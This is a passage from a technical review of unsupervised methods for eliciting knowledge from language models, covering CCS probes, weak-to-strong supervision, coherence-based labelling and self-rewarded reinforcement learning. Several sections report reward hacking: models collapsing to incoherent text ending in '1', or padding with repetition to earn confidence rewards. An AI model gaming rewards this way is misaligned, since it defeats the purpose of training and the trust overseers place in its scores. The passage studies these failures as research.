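| Probe trained on true labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS scored 4 points higher than the balanced answers, about the same as the gain from balancing alone. The difference varied by model, from a gain of 12.7 points to a loss of 2.2.

In another test, Burns, Ye and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one to mislead the model. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

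### Consistent and confident about the wrong feature

The case for CCS depends on the idea that few features other than truth satisfy both losses. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy them. For example, a probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse otherwise, has zero loss on every question. The theorem does not show that training would find such a probe, or that a probe as simple as the one CCS uses could compute the feature.

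In experiments, CCS training found unwanted features. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film-review prompt given to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Many CCS probes then separated the two words perfectly, and typical accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance.

A more realistic test added an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. With a model trained to follow instructions, the opinion had to be repeated several times to produce an equally clear effect. In a third test, the prompt described Alice's general attitude but not her answer. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, and almost half of them still learned her opinion on articles about companies.

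The added words and opinions also interfered with principal component analysis and k-means clustering, two standard methods for finding structure in data. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that all these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the hidden states. An image classifier that sorts photographs by background color fails in the same way.

Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), Fry, Fallows and colleagues trained probes on two parts of UnifiedQA using the same questions. The probe that gave confident answers was 52.3 percent accurate, while the one that gave probabilities close to 0.5 was 97.8 percent accurate.

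A probe can be accurate at such low confidence because CCS predicts "Yes" whenever p⁺ exceeds p⁻, however small the difference. Fry and colleagues also compared several losses across five datasets. CCS averaged 71.1 percent accuracy, while principal component analysis, which has no confidence loss, averaged 73.1 percent. Both methods compare each statement with its negation, and much of CCS's success seems to come from that comparison.

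### A strong model with a weak supervisor

Weak-to-strong training gives the model labels, but a less capable model produces them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used it to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small language model on true labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. A larger model, the student, then trained on those labels. The measure of success is

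share of gap recovered = (student − weak)/(ceiling − weak)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on true labels. If the weak model scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the student has recovered half of the gap.

A student that copies its labels perfectly also copies their mistakes and recovers nothing. To discourage this, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues added a term that reinforces the student's own predictions. They describe it as closely related to Grandvalet and Bengio's entropy minimization. For a yes/no question, the loss is

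loss = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here CE is the cross-entropy, f is the student's probability of "yes", and f_w is the weak model's. The hard label f̂ is 1 if f exceeds a cutoff t and 0 otherwise. Training on the blended target (1 − α) f_w + α f̂ gives the same loss.

Suppose the weak model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8 and the cutoff is 0.5. The push on the student's logit is the target minus the prediction:

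| α | Target | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.475 | −0.325 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | +0.025 |

At α = 0.75, the student becomes slightly more confident in its disagreement with the weak model. With this cutoff and α at 0.5 or more, the target favors the student's current answer whatever the weak label is. The weak label on an example can therefore lower the student's confidence in its answer but cannot reverse that answer. Labels on other examples can still reverse it, because training on them changes the same weights.

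#### The weight, the warm-up and the cutoff

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues increase α linearly from zero over the first 20 percent of training, to a final value of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. This serves the same purpose as the ramp-ups in image classification. For the largest students, α passes 0.5 after about 13 percent of training, so the weak labels are most likely to correct the student's answers before then.

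The cutoff t changes with every batch so that exactly half of the examples get the hard label "yes", whatever the student predicts. This rule resembles distribution alignment toward equal shares, but acts on each batch separately. The final predictions can still be unbalanced, since the rule applies only to the training targets.

This was a reasonable choice for these datasets because the researchers had roughly balanced the classes beforehand. But a random batch of 32 examples rarely contains exactly 16 whose true answer is "yes". The number differs from 16 by 2.2 on average, so even a student that ranked every example correctly would get wrong hard labels for about 7 percent of them. If 90 percent of the true answers were "yes", at least 40 percent of the hard labels would be wrong on average. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues advise estimating the proportions from the weak model's predictions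 when classes are unbalanced. They found that balancing made little difference in most cases but helped significantly in a few.

The other choices also differ from common practice with images:

| | Weak-to-strong training | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied labels | From a weaker model | True labels |
| Weight on own labels | Up to 0.75, with 0.25 on weak labels | 1, with 1 on true labels |
| Gradual increase in weight | Yes | No |
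| Own predictions used | All | Only those with probability of at least 0.95 |
| Input for making the label and for training | The same | Weakly and strongly altered copies |

Without a confidence threshold to exclude uncertain early guesses, weak-to-strong training relies more on the warm-up and on what the student learned in pretraining.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues also tried a consistency loss, which trained the student to answer a question the same way after rephrasing it. This did not improve results on the datasets they tested. Strong alterations were essential to FixMatch, but its network started from random weights. A large pretrained model may already handle rephrasing well, in which case a consistency loss would add little.

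#### What the confidence term achieved

The main tests used models related to OpenAI's GPT-4 and covered 22 language datasets on topics such as science questions and ethics. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median share of the gap recovered rose from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The researchers had tuned the method on smaller models and eight of the datasets, not on the strongest student.

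Adding the confidence term gave slightly worse results than plain training when the student was smaller. The term also helped little or did harm when the supervisor was almost as capable as the student, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with true labels. Reinforcing a student's own predictions is worthwhile only if the student is right more often than its supervisor when they disagree.

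Losses that simply reward confidence, including the ordinary entropy term, generally worked less well. They gave poor results when the classes were very unbalanced or when the researchers left out the balancing step.

Students trained with the confidence term also agreed less often with the weak model, mainly because they repeated fewer of its mistakes. In a few cases, a student matched the true answers more often than it matched the labels it had trained on.

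Another sign of copying is that accuracy falls as training continues. When the gap between the models was large, stopping plain training at its most accurate point, which requires true labels to identify, raised the recovered share by 15 percentage points. With the confidence term, stopping at the most accurate point raised it by only about 5 points, so less accuracy had been lost.

This protection failed when the researchers made copying easy by adding the weak model's answer to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Plain training then recovered 0.2 percent of the gap on average, while training with the confidence term recovered 4.6 percent, with an uncertainty of 10.8 points. Reinforcing the student's own predictions cannot remove the errors if those predictions already repeat the weak labels.

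### Replications and revised losses

Later tests with other models found smaller and less reliable gains. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained Qwen-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, under two supervisors. The table gives the share of the gap recovered, in percent:

| Supervisor and dataset | Weak labels only | With confidence term | Selective method |
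|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, science questions | 46 | 61 | 65 |
| GPT-2, reading comprehension | 4 | −11 | 15 |
| GPT-2, everyday reasoning | 21 | 27 | 35 |
| Qwen-1.8B, science questions | 45 | 59 | 71 |
| Qwen-1.8B, reading comprehension | 18 | 33 | 41 |
| Qwen-1.8B, everyday reasoning | 21 | 21 | 45 |

A negative share means the student was less accurate than its supervisor. On reading comprehension, the confidence term hurt performance with the weaker supervisor and improved it with the better one. The GPT-2 labels were only 65 percent accurate on that dataset, so the student may have started reinforcing its own answers before it had learned the task.

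The selective method in the last column trains the student to predict whether it can answer a question. It uses the student's own label if that prediction exceeds 0.8. Otherwise, it uses the weak label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. The student learns this prediction from other datasets with true labels, so the method has information that the confidence term lacks. With the better supervisor, removing this part reduced the recovered share on everyday reasoning from 45 to 21 percent.

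Other researchers changed the loss on the weak labels. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, recommend reverse losses, which swap the roles of student and supervisor. For a yes/no question, the reverse cross-entropy is

loss = −f ln f_w − (1 − f) ln(1 − f_w)

Reverse cross-entropy pushes the student's logit by z_w · f(1 − f), where z_w is the weak model's logit. The entropy term's push, z · p(1 − p), has the same form but uses the student's own logit. Reverse cross-entropy therefore also drives the student's predictions toward certainty, but in favor of the answer to which the weak model gives the higher probability.

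Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to judge which of two replies was less harmful. Adding the confidence term to ordinary cross-entropy on the weak labels improved the students modestly. Students trained with the term and reverse cross-entropy did better still.

There is also a theoretical argument for confident students. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) derived an upper limit on the student's expected error that includes the entropy of its predictions. Reducing the entropy lowers this limit if the other terms stay the same, but they rarely do, because making a student more confident also changes its disagreement with the supervisor and a remaining error term.

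Xu and colleagues tested the confidence term with six pairs of models on two datasets of paired replies, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. It beat plain training in all six comparisons on helpfulness but in only one of six on harmlessness, with changes in accuracy ranging from −0.4 to +1.7 points. They add that the term's warm-up needs careful tuning. Their own loss, which uses reverse cross-entropy only where the weak model is unsure, beat plain training in all twelve comparisons and the confidence term in eleven.

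### Internal Coherence Maximization

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) does without a supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a pretrained model to search for a set of labels that fit together, and only then train the model on them. The search maximizes

score = α · Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

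The first part, mutual predictability, is high if the model can predict each label when given the other examples and their labels. Labeling everything "true" can also make every label predictable. The second part discourages this by counting contradictions, such as two different answers to one math problem both marked "true", or reply A marked both better and worse than reply B.

The search begins with about eight randomly labeled examples and repeats these steps:

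1. Pick an example, which may already have a label.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the changes if the score rises. If it falls by d, keep them with probability e^(−d/T).

The temperature T falls from 10 to about 1.1 over the first 2,560 steps. The search therefore has a 61 percent chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the start, but only about a 1 percent chance by the end of those steps. Accepting such changes early lets the search undo mistakes before it settles.

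When the search started with every example labeled, whether at random or with the model's own first answers, it often got stuck in a poor solution. Starting with eight labels did much less harm, and accuracy on one dataset fell only moderately even when all eight were deliberately wrong.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3 models from Meta. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on different labels, with CCS for comparison:

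| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Is this claim true? | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | not tested |

The supplied labels are the benchmark's correct answers, except in the third row, where each training label is one person's judgment. In the last row, five human annotators were about 60 percent accurate, so ICM brought out an ability that the model could not have learned from their labels.

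The researchers also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies with a pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They used these labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then trained an assistant to earn high scores from it. On average, this assistant matched one whose reward model had been trained on human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. Another reward model graded the assistants, so the comparison depends partly on how well that model grades.

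The contradiction check was essential for comparing replies, because without it the search almost always gave every example the same label. When judging claims, the search rarely did this even without the check.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues designed one experiment so that ICM would fail. They built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because neither the instructions nor the pretraining could connect quality with mentioning the sun. A search for coherent labels would more likely settle on the model's existing idea of a good poem, and nobody could tell from a high score that this was the wrong standard.

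### Coherence as regularization

A theoretical account from January 2026 makes this dependence on pretraining explicit. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers as

coherence = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

If the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, this sum is the logarithm of the probability of all the answers together. In one of their examples, a model has these beliefs about a person's choice of sauces:

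| Burger | Fries | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise | Mayonnaise | 0.300 |
| Mustard | Ketchup | 0.175 |
| Mustard | Other | 0.175 |
| Other | Ketchup | 0.175 |
| Other | Other | 0.175 |

Considered separately, mustard is more probable than mayonnaise on the burger (0.35 versus 0.30), and ketchup is equally favored on the fries. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, with a score of −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries.

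Negative coherence is the number of bits needed to describe the answers using the model's probabilities. Maximizing coherence is therefore a form of regularization, which favors simpler explanations to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. Here "simple" means easy for the pretrained model to predict. ICM is closely related to this method, but it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

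The account assumes that the pretrained model approximates the process that generates the correct answers. If it does, the true answers are also relatively probable as a set, and pretraining supplies the information that labels would otherwise provide. Qiu and colleagues therefore regard the whole procedure, including pretraining, as semi-supervised. The poem experiment fits the account because the correct labels followed a rule that pretraining gave no reason to expect.

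Their main theorem gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy for a method that combines coherence with some true labels. The bound is highest when the model used to measure coherence is as close as possible to the true process. The theorem does not show that coherence works better than other kinds of regularization in typical cases, and the researchers have not compared them. They offer only a conjecture for why maximizing coherence without labels should achieve the same result.

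Their experiments give some support to the idea. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to math problems and for solutions that were wrong but convincing, then scored both with a much smaller model. When the smaller model scored solutions one at a time, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. But the honest ones scored higher on a measure of how well solutions to about five related problems predicted one another. Because GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, the measure may work less well on mistakes that arise naturally.

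In another test, a 1-billion-parameter model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 math problems in light of its other answers. Average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent over 40 rounds. Early versions sometimes collapsed to a narrow set of answers, so the researchers drew half of each round's samples using the original prompt instead of the model's latest answers. They also recommend stopping early if accuracy starts to decline, which requires some way to measure accuracy.

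## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

In reinforcement learning on math problems, a language model usually writes several solutions, earns a reward for those that end in the known correct answer, and becomes more likely to write similar ones. In 2025, several research groups instead rewarded the model either for agreement among its sampled answers or for confidence in the text it had written. Accuracy often rose quickly, but with long training on many problems it then usually fell, much as it does when image classifiers minimize entropy at test time.

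### Rewards from a majority vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of a benchmark without using its answers. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, the method takes these steps:

1. The model writes 64 solutions, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, even if only a small share of the solutions give it.
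3. Half of the solutions go into training. Each earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
4. Each solution gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
5. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

If 8 of the 32 training solutions match the pseudo-label, the average reward is 0.25. The matching solutions then have an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If all 32 match, every advantage is zero, so the question no longer changes the model.

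The table shows accuracy in percent before and after this training. AIME and AMC are math competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 math problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
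| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain there, 27.3 points, amounts to about eight problems. The gains on GPQA were much smaller, and one model lost accuracy. The models trained on the test questions, so these are not ordinary test scores. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on, and on MATH-500 it improved nearly as much as a model trained on the same questions with the correct answers.

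Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, it solved 25.9 percent of the easiest problems and 22.3 percent of the hardest, so something other than difficulty was limiting its accuracy. Training raised accuracy to 71.2 percent on the easiest problems but only 39.2 percent on the hardest. The average solution to the easiest problems also shrank from 2,339 to 624 tokens (words or pieces of words). The limit was 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have run out of space before giving an answer.

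The gains do go beyond repeating the original vote. A model that learned to give its first majority answer every time would be exactly as accurate as that vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, took 1,024 votes per competition problem from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 50.8 percent of the majority answers were correct. After training, the model's single answers were correct 68.1 percent of the time. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the standard method with known answers.)

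#### Correct rewards from wrong votes

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first votes picked the correct answer for only 37 percent of problems, yet 92 percent of the individual rewards matched those the true answers would have given. A wrong solution should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever its answer differs from the pseudo-label. This holds even if the pseudo-label is also wrong, a case Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

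This figure makes the training signal look better than it is. Suppose that, of 100 solutions, 17 give the same wrong answer, 5 give the correct answer and 78 give other wrong answers. The vote picks the wrong answer, and 78 of the 100 rewards are still correct. But only the 17 solutions with that answer have a positive advantage. Training discourages the 5 correct solutions as much as the other 78, so the model learns the wrong answer on this problem. The improvement has to come from problems where the vote is right, or from effects of one problem on another.

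### Rewards from confidence

Voting requires final answers that a program can compare. A confidence reward needs only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. He and colleagues compare four such rewards:

| Reward | Value for one solution |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Average over tokens of −ln V − (1/V) Σ ln pₖ |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average entropy of the next-token predictions |
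| Trajectory-level entropy | Average of ln p for the tokens the model wrote |
| Probability | Product of p for the tokens the model wrote |

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and the sum in the first row runs over all of them. Self-certainty comes from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025). It is zero when all tokens are equally likely and rises as the prediction becomes less uniform. Apart from the constant ln V, it has the same formula as the measure Arazo and colleagues used to detect confirmation bias in image classifiers. They computed it on wrong predictions and treated a high value as a sign of that bias, whereas here the model is rewarded for a high value.

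Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tried three ways of lowering entropy. The first fine-tunes the model on its own outputs, the second uses reinforcement learning with negative entropy as the only reward, and the third lowers entropy as the model generates its answer, without changing any weights. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reinforcement learning version did as well as or better than standard methods trained on 60,000 labeled examples. RENT, another 2025 method, also rewards low token-level entropy.

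Entropy minimization without weight changes let a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model match or exceed GPT-4o on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. This supports Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that entropy minimization brings out abilities the model already has, because a model with fixed weights cannot have learned anything new.

*No Free Lunch* (2025) tested self-certainty and both entropy rewards. According to He and colleagues, it attributes the early gains to models learning the correct output format, and the later losses to models losing the uncertain transitional words that support reasoning. The same reward can cause both effects because both come from making the text more predictable.

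### Collapse in longer training

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a majority-vote reward for longer and on larger sets of problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections: 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, 919 older AIME problems, and DAPO's 17,398 mostly competition-level problems. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. Shafayat and colleagues then measured its accuracy on three separate competition sets.

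At its peak, training without answers roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on all three collections. With MATH and the older AIME problems, it matched training with correct answers. With DAPO, it did as well at first but peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75 percent of the accuracy that training with correct answers eventually reached. It then collapsed, while the model trained with correct answers kept improving. Training without answers also collapsed on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

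After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the number 1. This earned the highest possible reward because all 32 solutions agreed. The reward had jumped just as accuracy fell, and the model's output probabilities had moved sharply away from those of the original model. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH.

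Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse within their training budget:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a labeled sample of 1 percent of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough to choose when to stop.
- **Voting once.** They took all pseudo-labels from the original model before training began. The results were about as good as with fresh votes, and training was much more stable.
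- **Using easier problems.** They kept only the third of DAPO on which the original model's votes agreed most, which requires no correct answers. Accuracy reached about the same level as with correct answers on all of DAPO and did not collapse in three passes.

Voting once works because the model's later mistakes cannot change its targets. Fixed pseudo-labels helped pretrained image models for the same reason. On the easier problems, the average reward soon settled near 0.9, so training had little disagreement left to remove. Shafayat and colleagues note that the model could still collapse if training on these problems continued.

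### How each update sharpens the vote

He and colleagues explain the growing agreement with a short derivation. Suppose that training on one problem maximizes

average reward − β · (distance from the current model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how strongly it counts. This maximum has a known solution. The new probability of each solution y is

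new p(y) = current p(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With a majority-vote reward, r is 1 for every solution that ends in the majority answer and 0 for the rest. Let p be the total probability of the majority answer before the update and p′ its probability afterward. Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ cancels Z:

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

Each fully optimized update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same constant. If β is 1, the constant is e, about 2.72. The table follows a majority answer that starts at 40 percent while another answer starts at 30 percent:

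| Full updates | Majority answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% |

The calculation does not use the correct answer. Three updates raise accuracy on this problem from 40 to 93 percent if the majority answer is correct, and lower it from 30 to 3 percent if the other answer is correct.

Actual training takes a small step toward the optimum and then votes again. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still approaches 1, with the remaining probability shrinking geometrically, under two assumptions:

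- **The majority answer never changes.** Every later vote picks the same answer as the first.
- **Every update makes progress.** The majority answer's probability rises each time.

The second assumption is too weak as stated, because a probability could rise by smaller and smaller amounts and level off at, say, 70 percent. The proof uses a stronger version, in which every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the full optimum. If that fraction is 10 percent and the constant is e, the remaining probability eventually shrinks by about 6 percent per update.

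He and colleagues checked both assumptions on four problems, with 1,024 solutions per vote. The majority answer to each problem never changed, and its share of the solutions rose from 7–15 percent to 98.5–99.8 percent after 50 steps. The main experiments used only eight solutions per vote. On average, an answer with a 7 percent share appears about once in every two votes of that size, so the first votes will often pick something else. The first assumption can therefore fail early in training, and chance may help decide which answer wins.

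The derivation also assumes that the penalty measures distance from the current model, which changes after every update. If it always measured distance from the original model, the optimum would stay at 64 percent in the example. He and colleagues' default runs had no such penalty, and adding one with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. They suggest that the reward and the penalty work against each other and make training erratic. A simpler possible reason is that the constant in the formula is e²⁰⁰ at β = 0.005, so the odds can grow almost without limit.

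He and colleagues only sketch a similar argument for the confidence rewards. The argument does not fully fit self-certainty, because a more probable solution does not always earn a higher self-certainty reward. The theorem also treats each problem separately, so it explains why the answers to one problem become uniform, but not why a model would answer 1 to every problem. That depends on how problems affect one another through shared weights.

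### Three votes compared with entropy descent

The majority-vote reward and the entropy term push a yes/no prediction in very similar ways. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) calculates the average push on the logit z when the model samples three answers and "yes" has probability p.

In the basic form of reinforcement learning, a rewarded "yes" pushes the logit up by 1 − p, and a rewarded "no" pushes it down by p. The model samples these answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, so the average push is

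p(1 − p) · (chance that a "yes" earns the reward − chance that a "no" earns it)

A sampled "yes" is in the majority unless both of the other answers are "no", so its chance is 1 − (1 − p)². For a "no", the chance is 1 − p². The difference is p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1, which gives

push from three votes = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push from the entropy term is z · p(1 − p). Rewarding each sampled answer with the log of its probability produces the same average push, since p(1 − p) · (ln p − ln(1 − p)) = z · p(1 − p). For single-token answers, the trajectory-level entropy reward is therefore equivalent on average to the old entropy term.

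With a very large number of votes, the more probable answer always wins. If that answer is "yes", the average push is p(1 − p), which is p times the push from a hard pseudo-label.

| Probability of "yes" | Three votes | Entropy descent | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.250 |
| 0.6 | 0.048 | 0.097 | 0.240 |
| 0.8 | 0.096 | 0.222 | 0.160 |
| 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.090 |
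| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

Like entropy descent, training on three votes has no average effect at p = 0.5, pushes hardest at around 0.8, and fades as the model becomes certain. Near 0.5, it pushes half as hard as entropy descent. Its relative strength falls further for confident predictions, because its push contains the factor 2p − 1, which never exceeds 1, while entropy descent has z in its place, which has no upper limit. More votes strengthen the push on uncertain answers, where the majority is most likely to be wrong.

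A common variant divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, as TTRL does. Ding shows that with three votes, this division multiplies the average push by √2 but leaves its shape unchanged.

### Rise and fall across five rewards

To see how general the collapse is, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with the majority-voting reward and with each of the four confidence rewards. They tested the model on AMC and two years of AIME. At first, majority voting matched or beat training with correct answers, but later its reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

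The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the number of solutions per vote, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of updates between votes. Nearly all settings eventually reduced accuracy, but at very different times. With majority voting, the model collapsed within 180 steps when it wrote 32 solutions per problem and within 220 steps when it wrote 16, but it remained stable for one pass through the data with 8 or fewer, possibly because more votes push the model harder. When the model made many small updates from the same set of votes, it collapsed within 20 steps because the votes no longer matched the changing model. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

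The rewards failed in different ways:

- **Majority voting and self-certainty** declined gradually and did not collapse within one pass.
- **The probability reward** produced very short answers. It multiplies token probabilities, so ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each earn 0.35, while a hundred earn 0.00003.
- **Both entropy rewards** produced repetition. They average over tokens, so a solution of 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 can lower its average to 0.1 by adding 400 tokens of predictable repetition.

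Unlike a yes/no classifier, a language model can earn these rewards through the length or repetition of its output, without settling on any particular answer. Majority voting prevents both because it compares only final answers, but a model can still earn the reward by giving the same answer to every problem.

He and colleagues call the rise and fall universal, but self-certainty is a partial exception in their own results. It stayed stable for every number of solutions they tried, though with little improvement, and it did not collapse with a KL penalty. This greater stability came with smaller gains, and the runs may have been too short to show a collapse.

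### One problem, a few problems and thousands

He and colleagues also trained the model on single problems, which separates sharpening from the effects of other problems. They chose 25 MATH-500 problems at random and trained a fresh copy of the model on each for 100 passes, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. They compared the model's answers before and after training, with the model always picking the most probable next token.

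In 22 of 25 problems, the model's answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong, a net gain of one problem. The outcome depended mainly on whether the solution with the highest reward was usually correct. In the problem that went from right to wrong, the highest-reward solution alternated between correct and incorrect.

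Sharpening on single problems therefore explains little of the early improvement. Another experiment pointed to effects across problems. He and colleagues trained the model on one problem at a time, using six problems whose highest-reward solutions were mostly wrong. In each case, the model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. These two problems were favorable tests, because the model had learned to solve them when it trained on them alone.

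The number of training problems then turned out to decide whether the model collapsed. He and colleagues drew sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained on each for 600 steps with majority voting:

| Training problems | Average times the model saw each problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 or more | 9 or fewer | Collapse |

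He and colleagues repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems using three random seeds and got the same result each time. With 32 problems, the reward rose to nearly 1 and accuracy on the training problems remained high. The model also stayed closer to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.057 after 600 steps, about half the value with 512 problems. They suggest that the model memorizes answers to a few problems without changing its general behavior. Once all its solutions to a problem agree, that problem also stops producing updates.

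This result helps explain TTRL's stability, since its benchmarks have between 30 and a few hundred problems. When He et al. trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and stayed up, both on those problems and on AIME 2024. When they used the same method on the full DAPO set, accuracy rose and then fell, as usual.

Stability does not require correct votes either. The researchers selected 32 DAPO problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40 percent of 64 votes. During training, one or two votes were correct at a few early steps, and after 100 steps none were. The model became consistently wrong on these problems, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. Better formatting could explain part of the improvement. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) propose a broader explanation, that errors on different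 problems largely cancel out.

### Collapse time as a measure of the starting model

Models differ widely in how long they can train this way before collapsing. In one comparison on DAPO, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A Qwen model of the same size that had first been trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, did not collapse during the run. He et al. therefore propose using the time of collapse to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers.

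The Model Collapse Step is the training step at which fewer than 1 percent of the individual rewards are correct. This can happen only when nearly all solutions to each problem agree on a wrong answer. If a model's most confident answers are usually right, sharpening helps it for longer, and the step comes later.

Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from training on correct answers. The step at which a model collapsed predicted this gain better than a common alternative, the difference between the model's rate of solving problems at least once in 256 attempts and its rate on a single attempt. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Measuring the collapse steps took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on correct answers.

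Seven models are a small sample. Their collapse steps form two groups, one from 14 to 22 and the other from 112 to 195, so much of the correlation may reflect the difference between these groups rather than a ranking of individual models. Model size also complicates the interpretation. Qwen3-1.7B lasted longer than Qwen3-4B, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama variant lasted about 40 steps longer than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart, although the larger models might be expected to be better starting points.

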